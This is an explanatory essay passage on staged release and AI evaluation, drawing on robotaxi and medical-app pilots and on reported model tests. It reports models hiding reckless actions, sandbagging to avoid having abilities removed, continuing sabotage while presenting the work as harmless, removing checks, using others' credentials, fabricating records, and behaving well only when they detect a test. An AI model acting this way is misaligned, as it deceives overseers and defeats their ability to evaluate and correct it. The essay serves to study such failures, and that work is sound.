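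Weather is harder to map. After its cars drove into flooded roads, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy. NHTSA records that all affected vehicles had this update by 20 April 2026. CBS News reports that in May Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

Some of Utah's limits have this weakness too. The pilot excludes severe acne, but the AI itself scores severity. It also excludes pregnant patients, which works only if patients know they are pregnant and say so. The limit to creams and gels is more robust, since a pharmacy can refuse to fill any other prescription from the app.

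### What a day of testing missed

Staged release can begin inside a company. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a new check before the company's own staff could use the model freely. Previously, staff could use a new model as soon as it looked ready in tests during training. Because Mythos Preview was so much more capable, Anthropic waited 24 hours before allowing it in internal tools where it could act on its own, such as the company's coding agent.

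During that time, a team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's encryption keys, but it refused, even under pressure. An automated system looked for misbehaviour in many invented situations, and the team replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, much as OpenAI does with its users' conversations. The team found that the model sometimes made up steps and claimed to have completed them, but saw no sign of a consistent hidden goal and recommended going ahead.

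Anthropic saw the worst behaviour only afterwards, when it monitored the model in use. There were a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. The model took reckless shortcuts to finish tasks that staff had given it, and at times tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic writes that it had not been aware of this level of risk when it first allowed internal use.

The size of the test explains part of the failure. In later monitoring, fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses contained an attempt to get round restrictions, and fewer than one in 500,000 contained clear dishonesty. To have a 95% chance of seeing even one example, testers would need at least 30,000 responses for the first behaviour and at least 1.5 million for the second, under conditions that match real use.

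The test conditions didn't match those of the incidents very well. The incidents tended to occur in long sessions on networked computers, which the automated system could not easily imitate. Anthropic also wanted few people to have access during the test, which reduced the variety of tasks. The team had only a day, so it concentrated on the most blatant kinds of failure.

Comparing Mythos Preview with an older model was also misleading. Every version that Anthropic had used looked less risky than Claude Opus 4.6 on every assessment that isolated the model's tendencies. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's greater danger to its abilities and the new uses they made possible. If a model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor but does ten times as much damage each time, it causes five times as much damage overall, yet a test that measures only how often it misbehaves would show an improvement.

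Anthropic changed the model's training in response and added tests closer to the conditions of the incidents. It considers the final version greatly improved, though not free of the problem. When it gave the model to a limited group of outside users, it urged them not to use it where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse. So the fault was found during the internal stage, as intended, before outsiders had the model. This worked only because the early incidents were manageable, which Anthropic didn't know in advance.

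### What monitoring needs

Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how often people used the system as well as how many incidents occurred. American companies must report crashes involving driverless cars, but not the miles the cars drive, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. IIHS counted ten crashes serious enough to report to the police for Zoox, another robotaxi company, but without the mileage it couldn't tell whether that was a good record. In Utah, Nolla's monthly reports to the state include the number of patients it has served.

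Monitoring also has to detect incidents reliably, and about equally well in each group being compared. About a third of injury crashes involving human drivers go unreported, while robotaxi companies have strong reasons to report theirs. Waymo corrects for this underreporting in its figure of 3.77 for human drivers. Without the correction, the figure would be about 2.56, and the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The advantage is large either way, but a claimed advantage of 10% could come entirely from differences in reporting. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied largely on automated monitoring, so its reported rates exclude any incidents the monitor missed.

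Incident reports need to reach someone who can act on them, and they need to cover near misses. California's DMV restricted Waymo over events in which nobody was hurt, and it would have had no reason to act if it had received only injury reports.

Finally, someone must be able to withdraw the system quickly. Waymo owns all its cars, and in June it updated the whole driverless fleet within two weeks. Utah can end Nolla's exemption, and patients can stop using a cream. But a company that has published a model's weights can't take back the copies people have downloaded, so it can't return to an earlier stage of release.

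IIHS's president, David Harkey, thinks Waymo's results are evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". But he thinks the current data collection system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

### Is this an experiment on the public?

Critics object that staged release experiments on people who haven't agreed to take part. Utah has faced this objection since January 2026, when the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. According to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*, the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy*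 (2026) argues that renewing a prescription is not a low-risk task, because the patient's condition may have changed or a new drug may interact with the old one.

The Utah Department of Commerce describes its agreements with companies as a way to gather data over 12 months, not as an endorsement of anyone's technology. The state kept the Doctronic pilot but dropped two drugs from it. Hooper Lundy notes that the incidents reported in the pilot ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. With Nolla, the state involved the licensing board from the start, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

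Consent is a bigger problem for driverless cars than for Nolla's app, because an acne patient chooses to use the app but a construction worker on a freeway doesn't choose to work near driverless cars. Just before Waymo's freeway launch, California state senator Dave Cortese said the company was taking "a tremendous risk" by expanding so fast with so little local control (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

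Developers can reply that some conditions exist only in real use. Anthropic's experience supports this, since a dozen assessments missed what appeared in ordinary work. Waymo adds that waiting also causes harm, and cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument is persuasive for city streets, where Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but much weaker for freeway construction zones, because it depends on the cars already being at least slightly safer than people there.

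The reply also doesn't cover dangers that a company can foresee and test in other ways. According to Baron, Waymo's own engineers pointed out at the freeway launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. A test track with cones, closure signs and a patrol car could reproduce much of this, though probably not every odd arrangement road crews set up. For the rest, a company can put a trained driver behind the wheel, as Waymo has continued to do on freeways since the ban. The car then still encounters real closures, but the driver can brake if needed.

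## What if the system can tell that it is being tested?

A language model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, in which case even a very large test could give misleading results. Tests of language models often look nothing like ordinary use, and the models' training text may include articles about how people test AI. Waymo's software has little opportunity to treat a test differently from ordinary driving, because the car encounters the same traffic cones whether or not a trained driver sits behind the wheel.

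Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it acts on this. It helps to consider separately whether the system can recognise a test when asked, whether it does so unprompted, and whether recognising a test changes its behaviour.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers check whether a model can recognise tests by showing it transcripts from tests and from real use and asking which are which. Because the question raises the subject, the answers don't show whether the model would have noticed a test without being asked.

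To find out whether a system recognises tests unprompted, evaluators examine the reasoning it writes before it answers. They search for remarks such as "this looks like a test", usually using a second model. This method misses any recognition that the system doesn't write down.

The effect of suspecting a test on a model's behaviour is the hardest to measure. Researchers can compare answers whose reasoning mentions a test with answers whose reasoning doesn't, but prompts that look like tests are often blatantly harmful too, and a model may refuse them for that reason alone. Researchers therefore insert a sentence about testing into the model's reasoning, or cut one out, and let the model continue from there. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also "steer" it. They compare its internal activity on pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking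 to an AI evaluator", then strengthen or weaken the pattern that separates the two.

Measures of test awareness often give different results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models. In each model's best layer, an internal pattern separated test prompts from real users' prompts with an area under the curve above 0.7. Yet no model showed even a weak sign of awareness in more than 6.1% of its written answers to an honesty benchmark, and the internal pattern barely predicted which prompts would produce one. Steering three of the models towards the pattern, however, made them write about tests more.

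### How well models recognise tests

In an early large measurement, Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones well above chance, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026). Larger models tend to be better at this. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) examined the internal activity of 15 open models of very different sizes and found that the ability grew with size along a regular curve. When OpenAI later had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts for its work on replayed conversations, the model recognised nearly all the ordinary tests.

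Making test scenarios realistic hasn't solved the problem. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which four Claude models worked as research agents inside an AI company. None sabotaged the research unprompted. If each scenario counts as one trial, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the rate of sabotage in such scenarios. But all four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real data when asked, so the institute can't rule out that they behave differently outside tests.

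The institute's figures for two Claude models show why the method of measurement matters. Donnelly and colleagues report that, when asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions of a test fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who had only the models' written reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths.

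Training can lead models to reason about being tested even if nobody intends it. OpenAI later examined a stage of o3's training that was meant only to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tasks. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, while the share of ability tests in which it wrote this stayed at zero. The company also tracked "metagaming", its broader term for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor a task. This became more common on both kinds of test, but in a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed it in only about 0.03% of replies.

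Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a statement OpenAI published in December 2026 about how it measures alignment. According to the company, each generation of models is better at spotting tests. Clues include inconsistent replies from simulated tools, invented data, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular response. Models can even detect that a conversation is being replayed if the simulated tools contradict the original session. Because a setting that seemed real to one model may look artificial to its successor, testers need to recheck whether a test is realistic for each new model.

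Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, considers it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Heidari and colleagues mention that an outside tester declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### Does recognition change what models do?

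Two groups reached opposite conclusions in 2026. Aranguri and Bloom concluded that awareness of being tested inflates measured safety. The open models they studied mentioned a possible test in about 3% to 6% of answers on safety benchmarks, and in those answers the models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. To check whether mentioning a test affected the answers, they had Kimi K2.5 continue its reasoning from just before the mention and from just after it. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, report that in this experiment the mention itself caused the shift in the model's answers.

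Even at the top of these ranges, the remarks would have little effect on the results of a whole benchmark. If 6% of answers mention a test and the remark makes refusal 18 percentage points more likely, the overall refusal rate rises by about 1 point (0.06 × 18).

Donnelly and colleagues contrast this with the work of Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that remarks about testing had little effect on the answers of eight open models. They used four sets of 500 questions, covering harmful requests, situations in which misbehaving would pay, moral dilemmas and political opinions. In one experiment they compared the effect of inserting a sentence about testing a third of the way through the reasoning with that of inserting an unrelated sentence at the same point. The difference was close to zero on all four sets. When they removed remarks about testing that the models had written themselves,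 the answers shifted only slightly. In a plain comparison, answers with and without such remarks differed by at most 3.7 points.

The inserted sentence made neutral answers to political questions 11.3 points more common when it was placed at the very start of the reasoning, but it had almost no effect when placed a third of the way through. Knecht and colleagues infer that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. If so, the remark about the test reflects the answer more than it causes it.

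The small average effects have other possible explanations. The models rarely gave unsafe answers, so awareness had little room to make them look safer. A model that already refuses 97% of harmful requests can gain at most 3 percentage points. Opposite effects also partly cancelled out, as GPT-OSS-120b's political answers became 26.1 points more left-leaning while other affected models became more neutral. Qwen3-32B produced most of the effect on safety.

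### What the model thinks the test is for

Zhuang and Aranguri studied the same model in more detail. They chose 55 harmful prompts that often made it mention tests, and sampled 500 answers to each. They sorted the answers by whether the model mentioned a test of its abilities, such as following complicated instructions, or a test of its safety, such as refusing when it should.

| What the reasoning mentions | Share of answers | Refusal rate |
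|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of ability | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both kinds | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test with no stated purpose | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Some of these differences come from the prompts, since the most harmful ones may make the model more likely both to refuse and to mention safety tests. But the gap remained when Zhuang and Aranguri compared answers to the same prompts. The model complied 57% of the time when it mentioned a test of ability and 25% when it mentioned a test of safety.

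They also inserted such remarks into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test. The compliance rate differed by 21.9 points between the two remarks they highlight. The paper contradicts itself about which kind of remark made the model comply more, so this experiment supports only the claim that the content of the remark matters.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models' behaviour in a test with their behaviour in similar situations from real use. The test measured whether a coding agent heeds warnings it comes across during a long task. Infobae reports that all six models heeded warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 points, although one might expect models to behave better when tested.

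The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases, but they often misread the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material. Presumably they treated the warning as the planted instruction.

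Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying that the run was an evaluation didn't significantly change the success rate, but stating its correct purpose raised the rate substantially, and stating a wrong purpose lowered it. This may help explain the near-zero effects in the eight open models, because Knecht and colleagues inserted sentences about testing that didn't refer to a particular benchmark.

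The test runs only approximately matched the real cases, and all six models came from one company. Still, a regulator who relied on this test would have underestimated how often the models heed warnings in real use, and might have rejected a system that deserved approval.

The direction of the effect can also depend on the model. In *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an exploratory report on 32,170 answers, telling the models that safety researchers were about to review the response made Claude Opus 4.7 about 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests and Qwen3-235B 22 points more likely. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on the prompts used for this comparison.

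Newer models may react more strongly than the ones in these experiments. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested two Claude models on a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the previous version, Fable 5.1, only went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds more widely, the small effects in older open models are a poor guide to how strongly current models react.

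### Awareness that never appears in writing

Deleting a model's remark about being tested may leave whatever prompted it in place. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before such a remark and let the model continue, it made another one in 66% of cases. Knecht and colleagues often gave up after 20 failed attempts to get a continuation without one. Even when a continuation didn't mention a test, the model may have been responding to signs of one in the prompt.

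In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models that had learned in training to use type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, more often in settings that looked like tests. The researchers resampled the models' reasoning until they detected no mention of testing. The gap in type hint use between tests and ordinary use was still 7.0 points in one model and 65.3 points in another. Because the habit was planted, the experiment doesn't show that models develop such habits by themselves, but it does show that such a habit can persist without any written sign.

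Experiments on a model's internal activity can investigate awareness of testing that the model doesn't write down, though the results are hard to interpret. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then wrote less about tests and misbehaved more. In a later system card that Ivanov quotes, weakening one pattern linked to testing led to moderately more misbehaviour, while weakening other such patterns or random ones had much smaller effects. The obvious reading is that these models behave better when they think they're being tested.

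Feng, Minegishi and colleagues offer another explanation in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026). They identified 5,000 neurons in the open model QwQ-32B whose activity was unusual when it wrote about tests, and held them at their ordinary level. The model almost stopped mentioning tests. It also refused fewer harmful requests, even in answers that didn't mention a test. The drop in remarks about tests explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals.

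About half of the drop occurred more directly, because the same neurons also push the model towards refusing. So when researchers suppress the signs of awareness and see more bad behaviour, they may have also removed some of the model's tendency to refuse. This result partly supports both sides of the dispute. Written remarks have little effect by themselves, as Knecht and colleagues found, but they tend to accompany internal activity that does affect refusals.

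A model may also respond to the typical features of a test without identifying it as one. Deckenbach, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer*, trained three open models on invented documents that described these features, such as ethical dilemmas, placeholder names and unusually generous access. The documents contained no test questions. After training, one model's refusal rate on a benchmark of harmful tasks rose from 9.7% to 30.7%, and its rate of harmful actions on another benchmark fell from 39.7% to 2.8%. Most of the improvement remained when the researchers counted only answers that never mentioned a test.

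However, another of the three models refused slightly fewer of the harmful tasks after training. The documents may also have made models more cautious in general, since the first model's refusals of difficult but harmless requests rose from 4.5% to 12.2%. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to check whether the models also became safer in real use. If they didn't, the documents would have contaminated the test in a way that researchers couldn't detect by searching for leaked questions.

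For now, testers have no dependable way to detect when a model recognises a test but doesn't write this down. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three kinds of method for reading the model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

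This uncertainty can make good test results hard to interpret. In one OpenAI test that gave o3 a motive to falsify a log, the model did so in 95.2% of runs late in its ability training and in 0.7% after the rest of its training. Metagaming in its written reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI writes that o3 may have learned to act well for the right reasons, or may have learned not to write down its thoughts about grading. The company hadn't yet found a way to tell which.

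### Doing badly on purpose

A model looks safer if it does worse on a test of dangerous abilities, such as hacking. Deliberately underperforming on a test of ability is called sandbagging. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's risk report considers both the possibility that people could instruct a model to underperform and the possibility that the model could choose to, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

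One of OpenAI's tests provides some evidence of the second kind. The model has to answer questions and learns that a high score will have an unwelcome consequence, such as the developers removing some of its abilities and not releasing it. Late in its ability training, o3 deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of runs. The released version did so in 10.8%, and the behaviour persisted under many variations of the test.

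OpenAI also tried a version in which a low score would block release instead. During ability training, the model's reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly only in the version that gave it a reason to do badly. This suggests that the increase was due to the incentive and not just the presence of a test.

These results concern an old model and a test that states the consequences openly, which most tests of ability don't. They show that sandbagging can happen without anyone training a model to do it, but not how common it is in ordinary tests. Its effect on a score depends on which tasks the model chooses to fail. If a model that could solve half of a set of tasks deliberately failed a random 10.8% of its attempts, its score would fall only from 50% to about 45%. But if it failed every task that looked dangerous, a test of dangerous abilities might not detect any.

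A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the testers failed to elicit it, or that the model deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. Testers can run the same questions twice, once with a penalty for high scores and once with a reward. A model that lacks the ability should do badly both times, and one that responds to the incentive should do better with the reward. However, a model that detects that the incentives are part of a test could do badly both times, so equal scores don't rule out sandbagging.

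Sandbagging would be harder to catch in a model that also hides its intentions. In a separate set of tests, UK AISI gave Claude models a record of work in which an attempt to sabotage research was already under way, and let them carry on. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, and in 65% of those cases it reasoned about the sabotage while presenting its work as harmless. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 continued 3% and 4% of the time, and showed that mismatch in only 5% to 8% of cases. Claude Opus 4.7 never continued the sabotage. Models will rarely take over work in which sabotage has already begun, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, but the tests show that a model's account of what it did can differ from its reasoning.

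### Two systems that no test can separate

Imagine that a clinic is choosing between two assistants. One never reveals patients' records. The other protects them whenever something suggests a test, and otherwise gives them to anyone who asks. If every test contains such a sign, both assistants will get a perfect score. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this into a general argument:

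1. Testers observe a system in a limited set of situations.
2. The system's behaviour can depend on anything it can observe that tends to differ between tests and real use, such as the wording of its instructions.
3. Two possible systems behave identically in all the situations that the testers observe, but differently in some others.
4. Any given set of test results is then exactly as probable from one system as from the other.
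5. So no score, and no way of analysing the results, can show which of the two the testers have.

In terms of evidence, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so even a million clean prompts leave the odds where they started.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, and it depends mostly on the third step. That step is the assumption that such a pair of systems is possible, and it doesn't show that any real product belongs to one. The argument applies equally to systems that deceive no one, such as the assistant that gives dangerous advice only in Portuguese.

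Santos-Grueiro illustrates the argument with simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge across the lava, but in use they are there only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 simulated runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time in tests and the second 0.008%. In use, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro designed the second agent to behave this way, so the gap isn't a discovery about AI systems, but it shows that a system can almost never fail in tests and still fail often in use.

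As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open language model, on about 1,500 examples. The model was trained to output a label meaning "refuse" when its instructions identified the setting as an evaluation, and one meaning "comply" when they identified it as real use. On new prompts it chose the right label every time. A tester who always used the evaluation wording would have seen only refusals.

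Rewording the announcements broke the switch. Across 2,880 prompts with paraphrased instructions, the model gave the right label only 15.9% of the time, and in two-thirds of cases it gave no valid label. It output "comply" only once. Santos-Grueiro reasonably takes this as a further reason to distrust results from standard wordings. But the result also suggests that this switch would have been easy to expose, because a tester who rephrased the instructions would have noticed that something was wrong.

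### How much the argument should worry a regulator

The argument shows that a dangerous system can get a perfect score, but a regulator also needs some idea of how likely that is. Suppose that before any tests, a regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that an assistant is acceptable, a 35% chance that it is openly unsafe, and a 5% chance that it is unsafe only outside tests. If the assistant passes a large, clean test, the regulator can practically rule out that it is openly unsafe. The chance that it is acceptable then rises to 60/65, or 92%, and the chance that it is unsafe only outside tests rises to 8%.

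The test was therefore very useful, even though it didn't separate the two remaining possibilities, whose odds stayed at 12 to 1. More tests of the same kind won't raise confidence above 92%, so going higher requires different evidence.

How the developer trained the system is one source of evidence about whether it behaves differently in tests. It seems less likely to do so if nothing in its training rewarded that behaviour. Santos-Grueiro argues that ordinary training can't be relied on to exclude such behaviour, since a small amount of standard fine-tuning produced it in one model. But the training examples taught that model the behaviour explicitly, so the result is weak evidence about how often it arises untaught in real products.

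Ordinary training can still produce something similar, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests that resembled its training scenarios but not in other situations. But Anthropic discovered this with other tests. Two systems that perform the same on one set of tests may perform quite differently on another, and the argument rules out a solution only for situations that testers never observe.

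The argument also weakens as tests become harder to recognise, because a system can't respond to a difference it can't detect. Santos-Grueiro gives a limit on how far the rate of any behaviour can differ between tests and use:

largest possible gap = sqrt(2 × I)

Here I is the information, in nats, that everything the system can observe gives about whether it is being tested, assuming tests and real use are equally common. If the best possible guess from those observations is right 60% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, I is about 0.020 and the gap can be at most 20 percentage points. At 51%, I is about 0.0002 and the limit is 2 points. If a model recognises a test 99% of the time, the formula gives a limit above 100 points, so it does not restrict the gap.

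The limit depends on the best guess that anyone could make from what the model sees. Testers can't calculate it from the model's own guesses, because the model may use clues that it doesn't report. A limit of 2 points is far too loose for serious harms, since it would allow a harm that never occurs in tests to occur in one of every 50 real uses. For a limit of one in 10,000, the best guess could be right at most 50.005% of the time, and testers would need hundreds of millions of transcripts to measure a success rate that precisely. Realistic tests are therefore much better at ruling out large differences in common behaviour than small differences in the rate of serious harms.

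A system that relies on recognising tests would have to recognise nearly all of them to avoid being caught. Suppose it spots each test case independently 99% of the time and always misbehaves when it doesn't. Its chance of getting through 500 cases without being caught is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Large and varied tests are good at exposing such a system. They are much less effective if the system misbehaves in only one in 100 of the cases it takes for real, because it would then get through the same 500 cases about 95% of the time. A system could also treat every doubtful case as a test, but it would then behave well in many real cases too.

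Finally, developers can observe real use as well as tests. Hsu and Arnesen found their gap this way. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that OpenAI now combines fixed tests with monitoring and with AI agents that search for failures. These agents vary the situation in ways that a fixed test doesn't. According to Infobae, they have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user.

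A model that can tell when it is being monitored could behave differently in the kinds of use that a developer does not monitor. In OpenAI's tests, o3 sometimes reasoned about whether anyone could see the code it ran. Business Standard reports that, in Anthropic's view, models may understand how they are monitored better than researchers believe.

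## What should a decision to approve a system rest on?

A clinic deciding whether to install an AI assistant for patients may have test scores, a red-team report, trial results and some months of monitoring data. Someone still has to judge how far to trust each one and, given the remaining uncertainty, weigh the harm of a wrong approval against the harm of making patients wait.

### Result, assessment and decision

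In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) proposes keeping three separate records so that nobody can present one as another. The test result contains the counts, such as no missed emergencies in 600 cases. The evidence assessment states how well the evidence supports each claim, and why. The decision states what the authority permits, for whom and until when.

Each claim in the assessment gets a status of supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. "Supported" means supported for the version, population and conditions tested. If the claim is about a rate, the authority has to set the highest tolerable rate before the test, and the claim counts as supported only if the upper confidence limit is at or below that rate. Suppose the clinic will tolerate one missed emergency in 1,000, or 0.1%. After 600 cases without a miss, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5%, so the claim is unresolved.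 Supporting it would take about 3,000 cases without a miss.

The authority can then allow the system, restrict it, pass the decision to a higher authority, require repairs and a retest, or stop it. Restricting the assistant to 5% of patients limits how many people it can hurt, but doesn't reduce the danger to each patient who uses it. So if a serious danger is unresolved, Srivastava requires a safeguard outside the model that blocks that danger, with evidence that the safeguard works. For example, a clinic that doesn't know whether the assistant would leak records can cut off its access to them. Human reviewers count as a safeguard only if someone has measured how many planted errors they catch at a realistic workload.

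Srivastava acknowledges that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system, if the tests were poor. Nobody has yet checked whether the framework leads to better decisions. Separating the records still seems worthwhile, because two people who disagree about an approval can then tell whether they disagree about the facts, the quality of the evidence or the acceptable risk.

### Evidence that expires

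Evidence applies only to the configuration tested, so Srivastava attaches to each piece a review date and a list of the exact model, instructions, tools, permissions and data sources. Repeating every test after every update would be very expensive, so the response to an update depends on its size and on how much the evidence relies on the part that changed.

| Dependence on the changed part | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
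|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

If the developer replaces the model, the assistant's old test scores become invalid. A test showing that the clinic's server blocks requests for other patients' records may remain valid, because the block works the same way whatever the model writes. When evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported goes back to "unresolved" and the authority has to review the permission it gave.

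These are suggested defaults, and it is hard to know in advance whether a change is small. In Gringras's tests, for example, the same scaffold raised one model's safety score and lowered another's. Srivastava also notes that many small patches can add up to a large change without triggering a retest, so the authority should limit the total change allowed before a retest.

### How much evidence is enough?

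A regulator can make two mistakes: approving an unsafe system and holding back an acceptable one. The expected cost of each choice is:

approving: probability that the system is unsafe × cost of a wrong approval

refusing: probability that it is acceptable × cost of a needless delay

Approving is the better choice if it has the lower expected cost. Let L be the cost of a wrong approval divided by the cost of a needless delay. Rearranging gives the rule:

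approve if the odds that the system is unsafe, after testing, are at most 1/L

The odds after testing are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so Kaur turns this into a requirement for the test itself:

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)

If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, the ratio must be at most 0.01. If the harm rate is 1% for an unsafe system and 0.5% for an acceptable one, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts. A regulator who starts with odds of 1 to 9 that the system is unsafe needs a ratio of at most about 0.09, which takes about 480 clean prompts. The table applies the same formula to other starting points.

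| Probability unsafe before testing | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 478 | 936 |
| 50% | 458 | 915 | 1,372 |
| 90% | 894 | 1,351 | 1,808 |

The formula multiplies the prior odds by L, so both matter equally. Making either nine times larger raises the number of clean prompts required by about 436 at a harm rate of 1%, and by about 4,400 at 0.1%. Two regulators who agree that L is 100 and see the same 600 clean prompts can therefore reach opposite decisions if one started with a prior probability of 10% and the other with 50%.

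If the prior odds are below 1/L, a regulator who follows the formula would approve the system without any test. A developer who is sincerely convinced that its product is safe would always conclude that no test is needed. This is a good reason for a regulator to ask what evidence supports the developer's prior rather than adopt it. It is also a reason to require a relevant test when the test is cheap, since a test that might reveal a serious fault is worth running even if the regulator expects a pass.

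### What a delay costs

Suppose a good assistant would get two more patients a month to hospital in time, while an unsafe one would harm 20 a month for ten months before anyone noticed. A wrong approval would then harm 200 patients, and a needless delay of a month would keep two from reaching hospital in time, so L is 100. If monitoring would reveal the fault within a month, a wrong approval would harm only 20 and L would fall to 10. Starting from even prior odds, the clinic would then need 458 clean prompts instead of 915. The clinic therefore needs less evidence before approval if it can detect a fault and withdraw the system quickly.

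A longer delay has a similar effect. If the extra testing took six months, a needless delay would harm 12 patients, L would be about 17, and roughly 560 prompts would be enough.

A decision to approve a system should compare it with what people would do without it. Srivastava measures losses this way, so the loss from a flawed system can be negative if the alternative is worse. For example, if an assistant misses one emergency in 200 but patients who search the web miss one in 50, refusing the assistant would leave them worse off.

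Regulators may find the harm from delay easier to overlook than harm from the assistant itself, because patients whom the assistant would have helped never find out and so don't complain. But developers profit from an early release and have reason to exaggerate the benefits, so a claim that delay is harmful needs evidence too. In the study by Bean and colleagues, people did no better with a model than without one, so delaying those models would have done patients very little harm.

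### Putting the evidence into one argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers break the overall claim into smaller ones, cite evidence for each and explain why the smaller claims together establish the overall one. Critics can then challenge individual steps of the argument.

The weakest part of an argument for approval is often the step that combines its claims. If the argument needs four claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true may be as low as 80%. Backup safeguards can also add less protection than expected. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time, both will fail together only 2% of the time if their failures are independent, but up to 10% of the time if the same problem defeats both. Srivastava recommends assuming the higher figure unless someone has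 shown that the failures are independent.

Kaur suggests calculating the most confidence that each source of evidence could contribute and rejecting any safety case whose stated confidence exceeds the total. Kaur is not sure this would work for arguments that mix numbers with judgement.

### The argument for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update*, published on 7 April 2026, makes an argument of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview. At the time, only Anthropic's staff and a small group of customers could use the model. The argument covers the risk that the model itself would take harmful actions inside Anthropic, such as undermining safety research, planting back doors in code or copying its own weights out of the company. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse by people or honest mistakes by the model. Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

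The argument's two main claims are that the model probably wouldn't attempt such actions and that, if it did, Anthropic would probably detect or stop most of them. The table shows which support for these claims comes from tests and which comes from elsewhere.

| Claim | Support from tests | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| Training probably did not produce harmful hidden goals | Training monitors caught about 90% of the known cheating tricks that Anthropic tried on them | Earlier models in wide use showed no sign of such goals; a review of the training tasks found none that clearly rewarded seeking power |
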